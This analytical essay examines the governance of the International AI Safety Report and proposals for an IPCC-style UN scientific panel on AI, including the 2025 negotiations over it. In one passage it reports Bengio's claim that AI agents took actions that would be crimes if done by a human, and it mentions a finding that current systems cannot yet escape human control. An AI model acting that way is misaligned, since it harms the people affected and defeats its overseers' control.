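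Bengio said that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not explain why. A general retreat from international commitments fits the timing better than a dislike of the findings. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. The United States also refused to sign that summit's declaration, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won't Join International Treaty*. In January 2026, four weeks before the second report, President Trump ordered the country to leave the IPCC and dozens of other bodies.

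The United States declined to be named, although it could have stayed on the panel and recorded a dissent in a footnote. It thus avoided any association with the text, including the parts its officials may have accepted.

The US government's absence probably had little effect on the report's content. Nine of the writers work at American universities, including Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. American scientists have likewise stayed in the IPCC's seventh assessment without their government. The absence is more likely to reduce the report's influence. By one count that Bengio and colleagues cite, American developers produced 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, so the government best placed to regulate the leading companies no longer publicly backs the report.

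The panel also has a wider gap in membership because it consists of the countries that Britain chose to invite in 2023. Only three of them, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are in Africa, and more than 160 UN members have no nominee.

### The ban on recommendations, tested on one passage

Under the 2024 rules, reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". Neutrality is again the harder of the two promises to keep. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say they make no specific policy recommendations, and that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach.

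The International AI Safety Report discusses companies' safety frameworks, documents in which developers describe how they will handle serious risks as their models become more capable. Most frameworks rest on "if-then" commitments. For example, a company might commit to tightening its security and restricting access if tests suggest that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

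The International AI Safety Report first describes the options. One table summarises the frameworks of 12 developers, including the risks each covers and what the company has promised to do at each level of danger. Other tables list methods such as audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in alphabetical order, so the order does not imply a ranking.

The International AI Safety Report then presents evidence, most of it unflattering to the companies. Their frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply with them, partly because no standard external audit exists. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others. The report also says it is too early to tell whether new rules in the EU, South Korea and California will reduce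 risk.

The Safety Report has a short passage headed "Challenges for policymakers" where a think tank's report would make recommendations. The passage lists three difficulties: deciding which of many risks to put first, working out which actors are best placed to reduce them, and understanding those actors' incentives. It adds that officials know little about how developers test their models. It mentions more transparency and systematic incident reporting only as measures that "researchers and policymakers have discussed".

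Readers who learn from the International AI Safety Report that companies keep their promises unevenly, and that nobody audits them, will probably conclude that somebody should. The report never says so, which is consistent with a ban on recommending policy. But it is hardly strictly neutral, because any honest account of the weak evidence for voluntary measures makes compulsory ones look better.

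A fairer criticism is that the passage is too incomplete to be the kind of map of policy options that Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted. The Safety Report's tables identify the options, but a minister choosing between compulsory audits and compulsory incident reporting would find little there about what either would cost a small developer or how much risk either would remove. Part of the reason is that few studies exist, as the Safety Report acknowledges in a separate passage on evidence gaps.

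The International AI Safety Report comes closer to comparing policy options when it discusses international coordination. Without coordination, according to the report, companies can move to countries with laxer rules, and harm can cross borders. With it, countries lose some sovereignty, have less room to experiment and may spend years negotiating. The report leaves open whether and where coordination is needed. Asked about priorities at the launch, Clare told China Daily that policymakers should try to understand the situation better, "regardless of where you stand on various policy questions".

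### The evidence dilemma

The Safety Report's best-known idea is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers. AI systems change within months, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The International AI Safety Report traces the problem to two main causes. Scientists cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output, or predict from tests how it will behave in use. Developers also know things that outsiders do not, such as what data they used and which safety problems came up in training. Competition and slow legislation make the problem worse even where evidence exists, because a company that delays a release to do more testing is at a disadvantage, and laws take years to pass.

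Anyone who thinks governments should leave a technology alone until somebody proves harm might say that this wording already favours early action. Calling the situation a "dilemma" implies that waiting can harm people just as acting can, so waiting is no longer the safe default. The wording also makes a "vulnerable" society sound far more urgent than "ineffective" rules. The report mentions elsewhere that a bad rule might delay benefits such as better medical research, but it usually leaves them out when stating the dilemma.

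But treating inaction as the default is not neutral either, because it places the whole burden of proof on those who fear harm, as a standard statistical test does. The dilemma's implications depend on quantities that the International AI Safety Report does not estimate. As in the calculation about inductive risk, let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, M the harm if nobody prevents it, and F the cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. This calculation adds *s*, the share of the harm that would occur before the evidence became clear. It assumes that a government acts correctly once it has the evidence, and that a rule adopted in time prevents the harm.

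- The expected cost of waiting is *p* × *s* × M.
- The expected cost of acting now is (1 − *p*) × F.

If no evidence would arrive in time, *s* is 1, and a 10 per cent chance of danger justifies acting when the harm is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary rule. If only a third of the harm would come before the evidence, the harm would have to be more than 27 times as bad.

The formula covers both halves of the dilemma. Slow evidence means a high *s*, which favours acting, while a rule that is hard to repeal means a high F, which favours waiting. The formula also supports a third course, adopting rules that produce evidence. Requiring companies to report incidents or publish test results does fairly little harm if the danger proves unreal, and it lets a government decide sooner. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the EU and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures.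 So the dilemma does tilt the reader, though more towards disclosure than towards restrictions on what companies may build, and an opponent of all AI regulation could still fairly object to that tilt.

Shortened versions of the dilemma tilt further toward acting early. The UN Panel's press release of July 2026, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), warned that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. That warning leaves out the danger of acting too soon, which turns the dilemma into an argument for haste.

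### A Chair with a cause

Bengio is also one of the most prominent people warning about AI. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that companies' AI agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a human had committed them, and that the Council faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Two months later he gave the interview reported in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory he founded to develop safer AI, so he has a professional stake in how people see the problem.

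Bengio's public stance on the dangers of AI matters more because he chooses the report's writers and has the last word on the text, which no IPCC chair does. Governments that doubt the dangers have reason to ask whether someone who has publicly made up his mind should hold that power. Some AI researchers doubt the dangers too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has called fears that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S."

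In practice, Bengio has responded by saying which role he is speaking in. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* interview for the 2026 launch, he said that AI was advancing faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". When he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, he did so as a researcher, not as Chair. The distinction is sincere, but few readers will remember it throughout a single interview, and even the first remark is close to a call for action.

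The text is better evidence that Bengio has kept the roles apart. Although he personally favours international coordination, the report dwells on its costs, and in February 2026 it concluded that existing systems could not yet escape human control. A chair using the report to campaign would be unlikely to have allowed either. Its contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive gradually. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of Bengio's fears, also contributed. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the Chair's views.

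Still, the protection depends on the Chair's restraint, because the rules insulate the text from governments but do little to insulate it from him. They require transparency about contributors' interests, but do not require him to publish reviewers' comments and his replies, whereas the IPCC publishes comments along with its authors' replies. Outsiders can therefore do little to check how he has used his discretion. Publishing the comments would be an easy remedy, and would still allow the Chair to be an eminent AI scientist with opinions about AI.

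### What governments have done with it

The Safety Report circulates widely, but this doesn't show that any government has changed a decision because of it. The UK government published the first edition's executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, and panel members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries. Australia's industry department has put both updates on its website, as the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025), and named the Australians who contributed.

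At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The interim report probably had little effect on this promise, because it came out the same month and the companies had presumably negotiated most of the text of their promise before they could read the report.

The report was better timed for the Paris summit in February 2025, but its reception was worse. The summit's declaration called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, which did not require a scientific assessment. Britain, which had commissioned the report, joined the United States in refusing to sign. According to a commentary in The Straits Times, the summit relegated talk of risk to "backrooms and side discussions", chiefly because of American pressure. Lawfare describes a similar turn in the G7, from concern about safety to messages about prosperity. The report may have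 kept the subject from fading further, but there is no way to tell. Its timeliness and relevance were not enough to set the agenda when the French hosts and the United States wanted to talk about something else.

Expectations for the Indian summit a year later were modest. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, announced that the report's findings would inform the discussions. Bengio told Transformer that he expected no treaties, but thought such meetings helped countries coordinate informally. If he is right, some of the report's influence will never appear in a declaration, which makes his claim hard to confirm or refute.

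In 2025, after the first report, the EU published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, and California passed a law requiring transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. Both deal with matters that the Safety Report covers, but the timing is little evidence that the report influenced them. The EU's code implements an act that came into force in 2024, months before the first full report. Bengio also chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the code, so his ideas could have reached it independently of the report. The 2026 edition describes both measures but does not attribute either to the report's influence.

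The idea of an evidence dilemma has the same problem. The UN Panel's use of it looks like uptake, but Bengio co-chairs that panel.

The influence of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C is easier to trace, because the parties to the climate treaty could copy its 45 per cent figure for emission cuts into a decision. The Safety Report has few numbers that negotiators could use this way. Its measures of capability come from tests that soon become too easy for new models, and it does not specify how far risk must fall to meet an agreed goal, because states have not agreed on one. No standing group of delegates is responsible for questioning its authors and drafting conclusions, as SBSTA is for the IPCC. Each summit has had a different host with its own agenda, and the next host does not have to consider the report.

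## Proposals for an AI panel: insulation from governments or a role for them

The Chair of the Safety Report has final say over its text, and no government has to respond to the report. Before it existed, researchers were already debating how much say governments should have. Between 2023 and 2025 they published several designs for an international panel on AI, most of which took the IPCC as a precedent. The researchers disagreed about whether an AI panel should also copy the IPCC's most unusual feature, governments' power over its summaries.

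### The argument for keeping governments at a distance

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that states might create. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would assess the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. Another would set safety standards, so the proposal separated assessment from rule-making. The Commission would be intergovernmental, but Ho and colleagues thought it would benefit from, and might even require, a "clear buffer" between its experts and policymakers pursuing their own states' interests. A few months later, the UK asked Bengio, one of the paper's 11 authors, to chair the Safety Report.

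In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, a group that included the heads of two AI companies published a shorter plan. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) cites the IPCC as its inspiration but replaces "Intergovernmental" with "International" in the name. Experts would lead the panel, which would have stable funding and cover only safety and security. To minimize its "entanglement with politics", the panel would never acquire the power to regulate or make policy.

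The most detailed plan came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, with an Oxford research group. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could be fast, rigorous and open to every country. They proposed that the UN produce a broad report every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments deeply involved. A different organisation would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, and independent academics would control its text. Governments might endorse the list of questions for the yearly report but would have little other say.

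These plans differ in scope, but the case for insulating at least one assessment from governments rests on four premises:

1. AI changes faster than governments can agree on a text.
2. The evidence is thin and experts dispute it, so authors cannot easily defend a sentence against a determined delegate.
3. States compete over AI, and will treat the drafting as part of the competition.
4. States have a political and economic interest in the findings, and will try to change the ones that hurt them.

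If all four are true, governments should not control the wording, but this does not rule out a role for them in choosing the questions, the experts or the dates.

### Speed

Pouget and colleagues say an IPCC cycle usually takes five to seven years. A five-year cycle that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would end in November 2027. Governments would be approving an outline written before anyone had used most of the systems that worry them.

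Approval takes up little of the time needed to produce an IPCC report, because the authors spend most of it writing. An AI panel could hold an approval session every year if the sessions reliably ended in agreement. But consensus lets any member delay a text, and it has let a minority of governments hold up the IPCC's timetable. A six-month delay does more damage to a report on AI than to one on sea level.

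Speed is therefore a good reason not to require consensus on the wording or the dates. But the ozone treaty's technology panel answers governments' questions every year, so a panel can work quickly even when governments choose the questions.

A yearly report would be hard to produce even without government delegates. Much of the important work on advanced AI is not peer reviewed, so a panel would have to check the quality of its sources itself. It would also have to gather material from companies, governments and civil society, in many languages. Even the Safety Report needed two updates between editions.

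### Thin and disputed evidence

The IPCC volume that Ho and colleagues use for comparison had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023 there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. Ho and colleagues point out that if states nominated the experts for an AI panel, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no established discipline like climate science to counterbalance political interests.

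An IPCC author who wants to resist a delegate's change to a sentence can point to the chapter behind it, which may rest on hundreds of studies. An author on an AI panel might have four studies, two of them about models that companies have since withdrawn. A delegate could then argue for a weaker sentence without saying anything false, because the evidence would probably be compatible with that sentence too.

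The field has grown since then, but estimates of the worst risks are still fragile. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts about estimating the risk of catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks. Modellers cannot check these estimates against past events, as insurers can with floods, because no such catastrophe has occurred and there are few good records of near misses. Most tests measure AI systems under simplified conditions, so modellers use expert judgement to infer the risk of a real attack from a test score. Where data are sparse, a small change in an assumption can greatly change the result.

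Weak evidence gives experts, as well as delegates, more discretion, and some of the experts' choices will be partly about policy, like the choice among dose-response curves that troubled the American committee of 1983. Jackson and colleagues note that the right assumptions depend on what a model is for. Someone enforcing a limit on risk may need an estimate that errs on the high side, while someone deciding which safeguard to fund first may need only a rough ranking. A panel cannot choose sensibly between the two without knowing what decision governments face. Governments should therefore say beforehand what they need the estimates for, then leave the estimates to the panel.

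Some designs would have the panel improve the evidence. Ho and colleagues suggested that the Commission organise conferences and publish research agendas. Suleyman and colleagues wanted their panel to help create new benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. This work would be useful, but it is closer to research than to assessment. A panel that had designed the leading tests would also be in an awkward position when judging how much their results mean.

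### Rivalry and national interest

Pouget and colleagues argue that AI is more entangled in geopolitical tension and national strategy than climate change is. This could affect a panel's report. If the panel found that one country's leading models had weak safeguards, companies in another country could use the finding to win customers. A government might also know about a dangerous capability from its intelligence services and prefer that nobody else assess it.

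Reports insulated from governments can also lose their support, as the Safety Report lost the support of the United States. A government that has little say over a report gives up little by withdrawing its support. It may also distrust authors it did not help choose, as many developing countries distrusted climate assessments before the IPCC existed.

An independent report also needs a host organisation, and rivalry limits the choice. Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts for their yearly report.

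| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes belonged to a small group of mostly wealthy and friendly countries, and China was unlikely to join the OECD's work as an equal partner. The International Science Council did best on independence and inclusiveness, but it often raises its money project by project, and a shortage of funds had weakened the independent climate advisers of the 1980s. The Safety Report still has no permanent host.

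The premise about states' interest in the findings is the best supported, because governments cut undisputed emissions figures from an IPCC summary in Berlin in 2014. But states do not always try to change an unwelcome finding. The parties to the ozone treaty approved a budget smaller than their panel's cost estimate without changing the estimate. Governments have most reason to fight over wording when others may quote it against them in a separate negotiation.

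States are not yet negotiating a worldwide treaty on advanced AI, so they have less reason to fight over a panel's text than they would during treaty talks. In its early years, a panel may therefore seem to need less protection than it does. It would be sensible to adopt protective rules before talks begin, while governments still don't know which findings they will want to remove.

### The case for involving governments

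*The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* (2024), an essay by Hadrien Pouget, argues that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". Pouget was also one of the two lead authors on the two-track plan, and the same worry lies behind its UN half. He and his colleagues wanted scientists and policymakers to write the UN report together because the work would build relationships among officials, who would later meet in other negotiations and make AI policy at home.

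Hannah Hughes's research on IPCC approval sessions shows how few countries use their rights there. In 2025 she drafted advice for people planning a scientific panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* recommends that those who will have to act on the findings help design the panel and produce its reports.

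She argues that to comment on a draft, a government has to find people who can read it, consult other departments and settle on a national position. By the time delegates arrive at the approval session, their colleagues at home know something about the subject. One participant in her research said that this work creates "ownership" of the result. This matters most for developing countries, many of which have no national climate assessment and rely on the IPCC's.

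It also matters which ministry a government's delegate comes from. Most governments run their IPCC work from an environment or climate department or a weather service, which may lack the authority to get other ministries to cooperate. An AI panel would have the same difficulty if a country's delegate came from a small digital ministry but its defence or trade officials made the decisions.

De Pryck, in *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics*, goes further and argues that the IPCC should accept its political role or become obsolete. On this view, politics is part of the panel's purpose, and an AI panel that tried to avoid it would give up its best chance of being heard.

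Defenders of insulation can answer that involving governments has not reliably led to action. Bremer and Wagner report that, after almost 35 years, many people inside and outside the IPCC see a persistent gap between its work and meaningful political action. Participation is also limited. By Hughes's own account, about 120 of the 195 member governments attend the panel's sessions, and only around 40 take an active part in decisions. If taking part creates ownership, most governments have gained little of it. The IPCC pays for some delegates' travel, which helps, but some of these delegates have had to leave before approval sessions finished because the meetings overran.

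Government involvement also has a drawback. Hughes acknowledges that as governments have become more interested in the IPCC, politics has entered every stage of its work.

Reports have also influenced policy without governments approving them. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the *Stern Review*, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the UK government. It had no formal link to the UN's work on climate, but UN bodies used it because it was good and answered a question they had. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose findings regulators use, lets governments comment on drafts but not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that its model would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids the technology's economic benefits.

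In these cases the reports had influence because an official or a regulator needed them to make a decision, not because governments had consented to each sentence. Hughes's advice is compatible with this, because she wants both negotiators and the panel to be accountable to the findings. Much of the learning she describes also happens when governments comment on drafts, before they approve anything. A panel could keep the comment stage and remove the veto. The Safety Report does this, although a single nominee from each country is a weak substitute for several ministries working through a draft.

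### Two reports instead of one

The two-track plan tries to get the benefits of both approaches by having governments help write one report and largely keeping them out of the other. The UN report is the weaker half because a broad assessment that takes several years and needs governments' approval would describe AI systems that few people still used. It might work for subjects that change more slowly, such as how schools adopt AI or which countries lack computing power, but governments would get their most widely accepted account of dangerous capabilities too late.

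The two reports might also disagree. Pouget and colleagues did not want either team pressured to match the other's findings, since that would compromise the independent report. But a government could then cite whichever report suited it. They proposed a formal agreement under which the UN would publicly request the independent yearly report as a source for its own, along with shared advisers and joint events. This would make the independent report harder to ignore, though a UN team that relied too heavily on the independent report could alienate countries that had no part in writing it.

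Pouget and colleagues thought a purely scientific report under the UN's name would combine the drawbacks of both approaches, since it might say less about serious risks than a specialist report would and still lack the political backing that comes from involving states. They conceded that if there could be only one report, a UN-led scientific one would probably be the most viable choice. In 2025, governments created a UN panel of independent experts whose text does not need government approval, which is close to the design Pouget and colleagues had warned against.

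### Forty states and 27 votes

While states were negotiating that panel, three political scientists proposed a compromise that would let governments change the text but make it difficult. One of them, Robert Trager, had also worked on the Commission on Frontier AI and the two-track plan. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended that a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry write a yearly report. Four working groups would give the committee material on risks, economic and social impacts, access to AI, and development.

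The compromise lies in a council of 40 states above the experts. The General Assembly would elect its members for three years, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open, and by custom the leading AI countries would always have a place. The council would approve the list of experts, which the UN Secretary-General's technology office would draw up. It would also review the yearly report under three rules:

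- The experts' text stands unless two-thirds of the council vote to change it.
- Any one state can add a footnote recording its dissent.
- The council approves the final report by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds.

A two-thirds majority of 40 is 27 votes. Changing a sentence would require that many, as would approving the report if the council could not reach consensus.

A lone objector has far less power under these rules than in the IPCC, where one delegate can hold up a sentence. A council member who dislikes a sentence and cannot find 26 allies can add a footnote but cannot delay anything. Morse and colleagues compare the footnote to a reservation, by which a state joins a treaty without accepting a particular part of it. In a mild example from the Safety Report's interim edition, Ireland's nominee recorded a concern that its general tone was "excessively negative",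 and the text stayed as it was.

Larger groups are in a different position. Fourteen states would leave the other 26 one vote short of two-thirds.

| States acting together | IPCC summary | Council of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can block a sentence, at the risk of being named in a footnote | Can add a footnote |
| 14 | Can block a sentence with less fear of a footnote | Can defeat any change, or the whole report |
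| 27 | Still need the other governments' consent | Can rewrite any sentence against the experts' wishes |

The power of 14 states to defeat changes protects the experts, because a minority that trusts their text can keep it intact. But 14 states can also defeat the report, which weakens this protection. Suppose 14 members dislike a finding that freely downloadable models make misuse harder to stop. They cannot delete it alone, but they can refuse to approve the report until enough of the other 26 vote with them to delete it. Those members will do so if they care more about getting the report approved than about keeping the finding.

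A third of the council could plausibly object. Opponents of the two growth promoters that divided the food standards commission won more than a third of the votes each time, so both sets of limits would have failed under a two-thirds rule. Those votes were on rules, and governments might object less to a report. But the states most affected by a finding would have good reason to look for 13 others to join their objection.

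Letting 27 states rewrite the text is a bigger departure from the IPCC. IPCC authors can reject an amendment that contradicts the underlying chapters, however many governments support it. Morse and colleagues set no such test, and they say a two-thirds vote could "overrule" the experts. Many developing countries negotiate together at the UN, and Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, mentions that he used to represent a bloc of 134 of them in talks on AI. If the council's seats matched the UN's 193 members, that bloc would hold about 28 of the 40, enough to change any sentence it agreed on. The 134 have very different interests in AI and would seldom all agree, but the rules would allow them to overrule the experts when they did.

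Two changes would remove most of these problems. The first would limit the council to amendments consistent with the working groups' reports. The second would drop the final vote, so that the report came out on a fixed date with whatever amendments had won 27 votes. Fourteen states could still block changes to the experts' text, but they could not block the report itself. Governments could no longer say they had approved the whole report, though, and Morse and colleagues value that approval because they expect it to bring publicity and political support.

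The plan limits the damage states could do by removing findings from the yearly report. Its working groups would publish reports twice a year, and extra ones on urgent topics, without needing the council's approval. A removed finding would therefore still be public, though it would lose its official backing.

Morse and colleagues cite as precedents the 36-state governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the 35-state board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both bodies help set standards for their industries. Voting makes sense there because somebody has to decide on a standard, but a majority cannot settle in the same way whether a safeguard works.

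### A research conference as the panel

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani (2025) proposes giving the job to scientists alone. He argues that the Safety Report already summarizes the evidence well, but that the field has no procedure for finding out what researchers agree on. He wants NeurIPS, the largest annual AI research conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, to create one.

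He suggests starting with small trials. A standing group would work on disputed questions throughout the year and report at NeurIPS. The conference could also hold debates and survey researchers before and after them. For one year, it could invite papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence. If the trials failed, NeurIPS could drop the idea.

The questions he has in mind are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which methods qualify. Jackson and colleagues found a similar gap in the EU's code of practice, which calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling but does not define it. A group of researchers could have real influence here without any government taking part in the drafting, because the law already relies on researchers' judgement.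 The ozone treaty relies in a similar way on its technology panel to decide whether a substitute for a pesticide is feasible.

His other example, computing thresholds, shows where the experts' role would have to end. Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Treaty proposals set this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Researchers might agree on how well computing predicts dangerous abilities and on what else regulators could measure. But research could not settle how much danger is tolerable or how many companies a rule should burden, and some of the range reflects those choices.

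Some AI researchers will object that policy is outside NeurIPS's remit, and others that the field is too divided to agree on anything. Bommasani answers that peer review already helps to form scientific consensus, and that NeurIPS has often widened its scope. He also thinks that people who disagree about the future of AI can agree on how to measure it. That seems right for tests, where even a failed attempt to agree would show what the dispute was about. It is less convincing for the likelihood of catastrophe, where surveys could record the disagreement but would do little to reduce it.

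Bommasani's idea of legitimacy leaves out governments. He calls a process legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. Cash and colleagues let the people who use an assessment judge whether it is legitimate. A ministry in Lagos might accept that NeurIPS represents AI researchers and still see no reason to accept its priorities. Visa problems also regularly keep some researchers from attending NeurIPS, although Bommasani expects online discussion to help.

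He also warns that running several consensus efforts in parallel may fragment opinion, which is a fair objection to the two-track plan. Reports that only summarise evidence can overlap without much harm, but having two bodies that each claim to speak for science encourages governments to choose between them.

### Pressure from developers

Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, and that many of its attendees and some of its leaders come from industry. He thinks the conference can manage these ties in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But peer review rules, which work when one reviewer has a tie to one paper, are much less useful when companies employ a large share of the people who understand the subject and help pay for the meeting.

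The early arguments for insulating a panel from governments dealt less with the influence of companies. Ho, the lead author of the Commission proposal, worked at Google DeepMind, as did two of his co-authors, and another worked at OpenAI. The proposal put a "clear buffer" between experts and policymakers but none between experts and developers. It also called for experts from the cutting edge of the technology, many of whom work for those developers. Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, who each ran an AI company, co-wrote the 2023 safety panel proposal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and others. That proposal called for a panel free of commercial bias, but also for one that would protect companies' intellectual property so that developers would feel comfortable sharing detailed information.

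These affiliations don't make the arguments wrong, and a panel does need information from developers, who hold many of the test results and most of the data on how people use their systems. But a panel that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason not to offend them. Developers can also influence the panel's conclusions by choosing which test results to release. Because small changes in assumptions can greatly alter an estimate of catastrophic risk, that choice may affect the estimate more than a delegate who negotiates the report's wording. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation for such models, and rules that give different audiences different levels of access to the details.

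Insulation from governments may make this dependence worse, because a panel of academics, unlike a government, cannot require companies to hand over data. Pouget and colleagues doubted that the International Science Council, their most independent candidate, would have as much leverage with industry as an organisation with closer ties to governments. They proposed a trusted intermediary that would collect companies' data and remove confidential details before researchers saw it, and thought government safety institutes might do this well. An assessment could then use evidence that states had helped to obtain without letting them edit its conclusions.

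Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* treats independence from industry and independence from states as separate requirements. Morse and colleagues come closest to providing for both. They exclude people with current ties to either from the main committee, and consult companies through an advisory council that could add a footnote to the report only by unanimous agreement. But each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties and would decide by consensus, so one of those experts could hold up the group's report, although no single state could hold up the council's.

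## How states negotiated the UN scientific panel on AI in 2025

UN member states were already negotiating their own scientific panel on AI when Morse and colleagues published their compromise. In September 2024 the states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in which they decided to create the panel and a separate meeting on AI policy, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They still had to settle who would choose the experts and what say governments would have in the panel's work. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led the talks as co-facilitators, drafting the text and looking for wording that everyone could accept.

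The talks began on 17 January 2025 and ended on 26 August, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists eight readings of the first two drafts between 1 April and 28 May.

### The developing countries' request for another IPCC

The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked for a panel modelled on the IPCC. On 19 February it proposed a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by states, and working groups of independent scientists (Group of 77, 2025). The panel would report every year, publish research digests every quarter, and identify gaps in AI governance. It could also go beyond assessment by commissioning new research, especially on questions that mattered to developing countries.

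In 1990 developing countries wanted climate negotiations moved out of the IPCC, where few of them were represented. In 2025 they wanted governments included in the AI panel. Both times they were asking for a forum in which every country had a seat, so the two positions are closer than they look.

In *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*, Mwaniki (2025) names Tony Oweke of Kenya's UN mission as the bloc's lead negotiator. Oweke has since written that the panel's independence from governments was contentious. In his account, developing countries argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and for a larger part in nominating experts, while the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

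This is the view of one participant, who negotiated for one of the sides. The bloc's statements show that it began by asking for much more than a tenuous link. His description of the other side is easier to support. On the day of adoption, Denmark's delegate said that the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Supporting independence also carried little risk for richer countries, since a panel chosen on scientific merit would probably include many people from their universities and companies.

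On 28 February the co-facilitators summarised the early consultations in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Under its proposals, anyone could nominate experts, and a selection committee would oversee how they were chosen. The paper did not provide for a government plenary or an elected bureau. Two weeks later the Group of 77 "strongly" rejected the selection committee, which it thought unnecessary if states elected the bureau.

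The co-facilitators then produced a first full text, known as the zero draft, and several revisions.

| Text | Who appoints the experts | Where states question the panel | Written outcome on AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | The Dialogue | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | The Dialogue | Co-chairs' summary |
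| Rev 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them elected by states | A "Plenary on AI", twice a year | Declaration adopted by the Assembly |
| Rev 2, 4 June | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | An Assembly hearing, once a year | Chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Rev 3, 24 June | As in rev 2 | An Assembly hearing, up to twice a year | Assembly resolution |
| Rev 4, 17 July | As in rev 2 | As in rev 3 | Negotiated declaration |
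| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As in rev 2 | As in rev 3 | "Common understandings" |

### The two committees of the zero draft

The zero draft split the panel into two committees, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by the civil-society project CADE. The UN Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, which would choose the research areas, set up working groups and oversee everything the panel published. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups.

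The 40 advisers would serve in a personal capacity and not formally represent anyone, but governments would elect them. Their only stated role was to "contribute to" outputs led by the experts, which could have meant sending comments on a draft or arguing over every sentence of it.

Several human rights groups warned in Article 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) that the Advisory Committee could "mediate or neutralise" the panel's findings. They also doubted that experts would work unpaid for a panel that was not truly independent.

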